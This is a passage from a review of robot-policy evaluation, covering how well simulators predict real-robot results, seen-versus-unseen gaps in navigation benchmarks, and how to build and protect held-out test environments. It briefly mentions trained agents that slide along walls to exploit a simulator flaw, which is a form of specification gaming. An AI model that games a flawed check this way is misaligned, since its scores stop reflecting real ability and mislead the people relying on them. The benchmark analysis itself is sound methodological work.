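Each of the studies above validates its own simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing ones: SimplerEnv, VLA-Arena and REALM. The researchers ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks and varied each task in four ways, by changing the image or lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled. With 20 simulated and 5 real attempts per policy, task and change, they collected 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real results.

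| Simulator | Image or lighting | Layout | Wording | New object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena ranks the policies perfectly when the wording changes, but its scores barely predict which policy copes best when the lighting changes. So a single correlation for a whole simulator can hide large differences in how useful it is for different questions.

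On the real arm, new objects hurt the policies most, followed by changes in layout, wording and lighting. The order was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena layout changes appeared far more damaging than new objects. A perturbation test in simulation can therefore be misleading about a policy's main weakness even if it ranks the policies fairly well.

### How much a few policies can show

These correlations are based on few data points. If the real and simulated scores of four policies were unrelated (and normally distributed), $r$ would still exceed 0.9 one time in twenty. With three policies, it would do so one time in seven. The agreement in all six PolaRiS scenes makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same four policies appear in each scene, so the scenes aren't six independent tests.

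Kadian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.844 with nine models, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 by Fisher's z-transformation. X2Real's correlation of 0.84, from eight tasks, has an interval of about 0.33 to 0.97. RoboWorld's 0.989 is much more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.94 to 0.998, but this doesn't account for the choice of scoring method.

A wide spread in strength can also inflate a correlation, as policy D did. The effect can be small, though. Leaving out the two weakest of Kadian and colleagues' nine models lowers the correlation for SPL only from 0.875 to about 0.84. But developers mostly need to choose between policies of similar strength, which is where correlation is least dependable. *A Practical Recipe* warns that Pearson correlation can be unstable when real success rates are close, which is one reason it also reports rankings and MMRV.

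### When developers tune to the simulator

A correlation between simulated and real performance may not hold for policies trained differently from those it was measured on. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained small policies on states very close to SimplerEnv's test states. A correlation measured on policies trained with real recordings couldn't be used to predict how these small policies would perform on a real arm. The wall-sliding agents are a similar case because they had trained in the simulator whose flaw they exploited.

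Before testing a policy in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues briefly train it on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes to adapt it to the simulation's appearance. Without this step, they found the correlation with real-robot results too low to rank policies accurately. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped it when they tested their own policies in PolaRiS, and the mean correlation was more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's, which puts it under about 0.32. The two results don't conflict, but the 0.9 correlation applies to PolaRiS with fine-tuning and can't be assumed without it.

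Jain and colleagues found that the correlation got worse when they fine-tuned for too long. In *A Practical Recipe*, light fine-tuning in REALM raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and lowered the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulation matched the real pattern of weaknesses less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

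This is a problem for a public leaderboard, because developers have an incentive to fine-tune until their score stops rising, which may be well past the point where the score best predicts real performance. Fixing the amount of fine-tuning for everyone would help. Choosing that amount using one group of policies and reporting the correlation for another would also help, since *A Practical Recipe* and Kadian and colleagues both chose their best settings using the real results that the simulator scores were meant to predict.

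### The case for testing in simulation anyway

Kadian and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect, as long as a method that does better in simulation also does better on the robot. Their robot runs took 40.5 hours and needed a person to watch throughout, while the simulated runs took less than a minute. RoboWorld's entire comparison of eight policies used only 100 hours on a graphics processor. Simulated tests can also start every policy from exactly the same state, and they don't wear out or damage a robot.

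Real tests can also be inaccurate, because they are usually small. If one policy succeeds 55% of the time and another 45%, the better policy fails to come out ahead about a third of the time when each gets 20 real attempts. With 1,000 simulated attempts each, chance would almost never hide a difference of that size. A simulator with modest errors could therefore rank the two more reliably than a short real test. But more attempts only reduce chance errors. If the simulator's errors favour the worse policy, as they might when one of the policies has learned to slide along walls, running a thousand attempts will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

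Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick estimates during development, but not as a full replacement for real evaluation, partly because simulators still handle soft objects and complex contact poorly. A developer could use simulation to narrow down many versions of a policy and test the last few on a robot. About a hundred real attempts per system are enough to confirm a remaining difference as large as AMP1's lead over π0.5 in the trials by Bagherieh and colleagues.

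## Building held-out environments and keeping them held out

To find out how a robot will do in a new home, a developer has to test it in homes that were absent from training. Room-to-Room, a benchmark in which agents follow written directions through scanned buildings, has one validation set with new routes through the training buildings (Val-Seen) and another with routes through other buildings (Val-Unseen). Agents usually succeed less often on Val-Unseen, and the drop in success rate is called the seen-unseen gap.

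### Why agents did worse in new buildings

*Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) listed ten earlier agents. Nine had success rates 9.7 to 30.9 percentage points higher in training buildings than in held-out ones. The tenth succeeded only 31% of the time in both.

The instructions didn't explain why agents did better in familiar buildings than in new ones. Instructions for both kinds of building were about equally similar to the training instructions, and the gap remained when agents were compared on instructions with the same similarity. Zhang and colleagues then divided training buildings into two parts, by floor or by side, and trained their own agent on only one part.

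| How they divided the buildings | Routes that cross training routes | Other parts of the same buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By side | 58.9% | 52.6% | 46.7% |
| By floor | 62.5% | 47.8% | 42.4% |

So between half and three quarters of the gap arises inside the training buildings, between places the agent has visited and places it hasn't. The ordinary Val-Seen set can't show this, because nearly every point on its routes also lies on a training route.

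A split can hide the gap between an agent's performance in familiar and new places. Touchdown, a benchmark for following directions through city streets, did not originally separate familiar streets from new ones, and an agent scored 15.0% on the development set and 14.2% on the test set. When Zhang and colleagues divided the city by latitude, the agent scored 17.5% in the part where it had trained and 5.3% in the other.

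Researchers changed the agent's visual input to find out what it had learned about familiar buildings. The standard input was 2,048 numbers per view from ResNet, an image-recognition network. One replacement was ResNet's probabilities for 1,000 kinds of object. Another was the area that each of 42 categories covers in the view, taken either from the dataset's labels or from a small network's predictions.

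| Visual input | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| Standard ResNet features | 56.1% | 47.5% |
| Object probabilities | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Category areas, predicted | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| Category areas, from labels | 55.6% | 56.2% |

Compared with no vision, the standard features added 17.6 points in familiar buildings but only 6.5 in new ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agent relied on low-level appearance, which varies between houses even when they contain the same kinds of object. The results with predicted areas support this conclusion. The small network computes these areas from the standard features, so they add no information about the view, yet success in new buildings rose by 5.8 points. But an agent given 42 numbers can also memorise fewer details of any kind, so the experiment doesn't establish that appearance was the cause.

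A smaller gap between success in familiar and new buildings isn't always an improvement. On the related benchmark Room-for-Room, the object probabilities cut the gap from 23.9 points to 0.2 because success in familiar buildings fell from 54.6% to 28.7%. Success in new buildings also fell slightly.

*Take the Scenic Route* (2020) found that an agent trained only on shortest-path routes can learn to navigate familiar buildings without relying on its instructions.

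### The gap in recent work

Training in more buildings can nearly close the gap in performance between seen and unseen buildings. In *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) added more than 1,200 scanned buildings and 4.9 million generated pairs of routes and instructions. Their agent reached an 80% success rate on the Room-to-Room test set, with a gap of less than one point, compared with eight points for the best earlier method.

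Adding more training buildings wasn't enough by itself to improve success in new ones. In one comparison, researchers added 800 buildings using an earlier method's route maps, in which 29% of the connections ran through obstacles. Success rose from 76.9% to 84.4% in familiar buildings but stayed at about 73% in new ones. With maps that had no such connections, the agent succeeded 79.8% of the time in familiar buildings and 76.0% in new ones.

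Gaps of six to nine points are still common in papers from late 2026 that report both figures. *Remember, Replay, Adapt* (2026) lists 79% and 72% for the original version of DUET, the model that Wang and colleagues trained on their larger dataset. *FireNav* (2026), a method for navigating during indoor fires, succeeds in 63.0% of episodes in familiar buildings and 56.6% in new ones. Its developers caution that the two sets contain different scenes, so part of such a gap may arise because one set is harder. In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) report that a compact agent scores 62.7% on 300 Val-Seen episodes and 53.6% on Val-Unseen. They had used those 300 episodes to choose the agent's settings, which may have raised its Val-Seen score slightly.

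The drop can be much larger in object-goal navigation. *VISOR* (2026) reports that one trained agent, DAgRL, falls from 41.3% on the seen split to 18.3% on the unseen split, and attributes such drops to unfamiliar environments and objects. The VISOR agent, which reasons in words before it acts, does worse than the trained agents on the seen split, but its score is about the same on the unseen split.

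### What a split can hold back

A building is only one of the things that designers can keep out of training, and each choice exposes different shortcuts.

| Held out | A shortcut this can expose | A shortcut this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Replaying one exact movement | Doing the scene's usual task whatever the instruction |
| Scene | Recognising a room, or going to a remembered place in it | Using a pattern that all scenes share |
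| Object | Recognising one particular model or reusing its grasp | Going to the place where targets usually stand |
| Instruction wording | Treating an exact sentence as a label | Ignoring the instruction |
| Task | Repeating the movement that went with a scene or instruction | Reading the task from the scene, if each scene allows only one |
| Combination of familiar parts | Relying on a scene and a task, or an object and a place, always going together | Recognising the particular scenes and objects |

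CALVIN's held-out scene is an example of the second row, because its blocks always start in the same places. Holding out combinations is the most direct test for cues that arise by accident in robot data. Because every part of a held-out combination appears in the training data, a failure is harder to attribute to an unfamiliar object or word.

### Splits in current manipulation benchmarks

In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) provide more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and a benchmark with eight types of task, such as picking up an object or opening a door. A policy may not train on benchmark data before the test. They balance the test episodes across scenes and kinds of object, and check that the robot can complete each one from its starting state. For researchers who want to train in these scenes, they split 120 hand-made rooms into 48 for training, 48 for validation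 and 24 for testing, and 12,000 computer-generated houses into 10,000, 1,000 and 1,000.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, used MolmoSpaces to test new scenes and new objects separately. They started from π0.5 and had it practise picking up $k$ kinds of object in $k$ scenes each, which gave 1 to 144 combinations. They then tested the policy on eight new scenes for each training object, and on six new objects in eight scenes each. With their best method, practice raised the success rate by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. Practising a single combination made the policy worse at picking up new objects.

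Practising with one object in up to 16 scenes hardly improved success with new objects, but practising with many objects in one scene each helped with both new objects and new scenes. A score on new scenes therefore can't replace a score on new objects. Results also depended on how much the new objects differed from the training objects. Success with forks and knives rose once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grasp. The same method did worse with wine bottles than π0.5 had done before any practice.

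*RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies held-out tests to control programs written by an AI coding model. The model uses recordings of a robot policy's failures to revise a program that switches between following the policy and commanding the arm directly. Wu and colleagues then score the program on other episodes. Their "unseen scenes" have the same tasks in a different arrangement, which is a much smaller change than a new building. Their "unseen tasks" are different tasks that need similar skills. On unseen scenes, the average score rose from 9.7% for the policies alone to 43.3% with the revised programs, and on unseen tasks it rose from 12.7% to 40.2%.

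The averages don't show some failures to generalise. On LIBERO tasks with swapped object positions, the program for π0.5 raised success from 8% to 24% on unseen scenes but only from 0% to 2.5% on unseen tasks. On RoboCasa-365, the program for another policy improved on the episodes the coding model had worked with, but its score on unseen scenes went from 27.9% to 27.8%.

Wu and colleagues also had the coding model write one program for four benchmarks. The model developed the program on newly generated episodes, and the researchers tested it on the benchmarks' standard episodes. On the WidowX tasks of SimplerEnv, revisions after the first raised success on the generated episodes from 65.8% to 68.3%, so a developer who saw only those episodes would have kept the revisions. But they lowered success on the standard episodes from 45.8% to 24.0%.

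*RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) holds out starting states and instructions on RoboTwin 2.0. The researchers train a general vision-language model to control the robot through tools such as a motion planner, first by imitating GPT-6 Astra and then by reinforcement learning. Training uses only plain scenes. One test also uses plain scenes, with five new starting states for each of 50 tasks and new instructions. The other uses 250 episodes with added clutter and a changed background, lighting and table height. Reinforcement learning raised success from 31.2% to 44.0% in plain scenes and from 26.4% to 38.0% in altered ones. The improvement evidently isn't specific to plain scenes, though the tasks were not new.

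### How a held-out set stops being held out

The version of Room-to-Room in which agents move freely has a test set of 18 buildings with private goals, and a server used to score agents on it. According to *PoseVLN* (2026), the organisers retired the server in January 2026 and now recommend Val-Unseen for comparing methods. *VISTAv2* (2025) reports that Val-Unseen has 1,839 episodes in only 11 buildings. Anyone can run these episodes without limit, so a team that adjusts its agent until the Val-Unseen score stops rising is using its test set as a development set. Karim and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on Val-Seen.

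LIBERO-PRO's role has changed in a similar way. It began as a test for policies trained on ordinary LIBERO, but Li and colleagues now train on some of its starting states and test on others. Their model succeeded in 1.8% of episodes before training, 57.8% after imitation learning and 73.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning is fair because both versions could practise on the altered tasks. The comparison with π0.5 doesn't show which system handles unexpected changes better, because Li and colleagues' model had practised on these changes.

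HarnessPAI, the agent that narrowly beat AMP1 on LIBERO-PRO, had practised on some of the evaluation seeds. Bagherieh and colleagues point out that it also uses a VLA trained on LIBERO demonstrations, which reveal what the success check accepts.

Their results suggest that the demonstrations mattered more. HarnessPAI's whole lead comes from the Goal suite, where it scored 94.6% with swapped positions and 97.8% with changed tasks, compared with 81.4% and 91.4% for AMP1. The Goal suite is also where AMP1 most often ended an episode in a state that looked right to people but failed the check. AMP1 was ahead on the Object and Spatial suites, although HarnessPAI could practise on those too.

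Practice is legitimate when developers report it as practice. Bagherieh and colleagues report results with and without it on RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots. AMP1 succeeded in 26.4% of episodes without practice and in 84.1% after practising the same tasks in other layouts. The second figure is useful to someone who can let a robot practise in its workplace, but it would be misleading as an estimate of how well the robot performs before it has practised there.

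Scoring rules can raise scores on held-out buildings, just as practice in those buildings can. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 80% on 100 Val-Unseen episodes and 88% in an extended evaluation. The preparation used only training buildings, so the test buildings were properly held out. But the extended evaluation kept all earlier successes and took the better value for each episode, so the score could not fall. The 80% is the fairer comparison with agents that had one attempt.

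Memory carried between episodes raises a related problem. Wu and colleagues' programs start each evaluation with an empty memory and fill it as they go, so later test episodes can benefit from earlier ones. In the GPT-6 Astra evaluation, test episodes share no history. Either rule is reasonable, but the resulting scores measure different things.

### A split for an invented household benchmark

Suppose a team wants to test whether a robot can fetch a named object and take it to a named place in an unfamiliar house. The team has 20 kinds of object and 60 scanned houses, each furnished in four ways, for a total of 240 scenes.

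Building a held-out environment starts with listing the ways a robot might score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The robot could recognise the house and do the task that usually goes with it, or go to the usual place for a mug without looking for one. The target might always be the object nearest the robot's starting point, because the task's writer chose that object first. The success check might accept an object that the robot has only pushed close to its destination.

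Next, the team has to keep near-duplicates in the same split. If it picked 48 of the 240 scenes at random for testing, about 99% of them would have at least one other version of the same house in training. It therefore splits by house, with 42 houses for training, 6 for development and 12 for testing. One would group questions about the same room in a text-only test in the same way. The team also sorts objects by the grasp they need and holds out whole groups, because Korniak and colleagues' results suggest that a knife is not really new to a robot that has practised with spatulas.

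The team then crosses the two factors, so that every combination of familiar and new has its own score. The episodes in familiar houses use new starting states. The results for one policy might be:

| | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar houses | 80% | 60% |
| New houses | 70% | 30% |

New houses alone lower the success rate by 10 percentage points, and new objects alone lower it by 20. If these drops added up, the policy would still succeed half the time with both, but it succeeds only 30% of the time. If a benchmark reported only the bottom right cell, readers could not tell whether the policy struggled mainly with new houses, new objects or the combination.

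Each scene contains four possible targets and three destinations, and the team asks for all 12 combinations equally often. If a policy can complete only one task per episode, it should succeed at most one time in 12, or 8.3%, without the instruction. The team trains a policy this way and tests it on the development houses. If it scores 25%, something in the scenes must give away the task, and the team can check whether the target tends to be the object nearest the robot. The team also trains a policy without a camera to measure how often it can succeed by relying on where objects usually are. If mugs are on the counter in 70% of houses, as they might be in real life, the team can keep that proportion and report results for the other 30% separately.

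A third control is a program that is given the location of everything in the house. If it succeeds 95% of the time in familiar houses and 85% in new ones, the new houses are physically harder, and about 10 points of any policy's gap between the two may be due to that difficulty rather than to what the policy learned.

The rules on training data need as much care as the scenes. The team could run separate rankings for systems that use no data from the benchmark, systems that train only on the official training houses, and systems that practise in the test houses. Without such rules, a developer could record demonstrations close to the test states, which is how a policy with 22 million parameters came close to the best scores on SimplerEnv. Entrants would also state what data their models had previously trained on, how many attempts they made at each episode and whether memory carries over.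 The team puts the thresholds for success in the instructions, for example "open the drawer at least halfway", to stop demonstrations from giving away the success check.

Finally, the team publishes the result of every episode, along with the house, the objects and which object the robot touched first. Others can then compare two policies on the same episodes and see how much results vary between houses. This variation can be large. Karim and colleagues' agent averages 53.3% on Val-Unseen, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 58.8% when they account for differences between the 11 buildings. Treating all 1,839 episodes as independent would give only about 51% to 56%. The invented benchmark, with 12 test houses, would have the same weakness, and adding houses would help more than adding episodes in the same houses.

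### The costs of stricter tests

The more a test differs from training, the harder it is to say why a policy failed. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use five levels, each of which keeps the changes from the levels below it. The levels introduce, in order, small shifts in position, larger shifts, rearranged scenes, altered or unfamiliar objects, and reworded instructions. After training on their demonstrations, π0.5 succeeds in 65.2%, 53.2%, 36.0%, 24.1% and 18.0% of episodes. The drop after rewording is the smallest, at 6.1 points, but it is a quarter of the remaining successes, and the benchmark never tests rewording in otherwise unchanged scenes. The fourth level also mixes two difficulties, and π0.5 succeeds in 28.9% of that level's episodes with confusingly similar objects but only 7.2% of those with unfamiliar ones.

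Training data can also make results harder to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% on the easiest level after training on LIBERO-X demonstrations and 0.9% after training on LIBERO-Plus demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the more varied movements in their data. However, the easiest level closely resembles their training scenes, so familiarity could explain much of the difference.

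Private tests are harder to tune to, but outsiders can't check them. Bagherieh and colleagues could trace many of AMP1's failures on RoboLab-120 to flaws in 25 of the benchmark's 120 tasks because they had access to the episodes. On the other 95 tasks, AMP1 succeeded 96.2% of the time. On a private benchmark, the same flaws would look like failures of the policy. Private tests also need someone to keep running them, as the closure of the navigation server shows. One compromise is to keep a set of test houses private for a year, then publish it and replace it with a new one.

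Computer-generated scenes make a test set easy to replace, but all scenes from one generator follow the same rules. Kim and colleagues used a language model to help generate 110,000 MolmoSpaces scenes, from museums to cat cafés, and biased the placement of large objects to avoid blocking the way between doors. An agent trained in such scenes could learn that the way to the next door is always clear. That habit would help it on a test of thousands of new scenes from the same generator. Testing it in a few dozen hand-made or scanned rooms could expose the habit, but such a small set would give a much less precise score.
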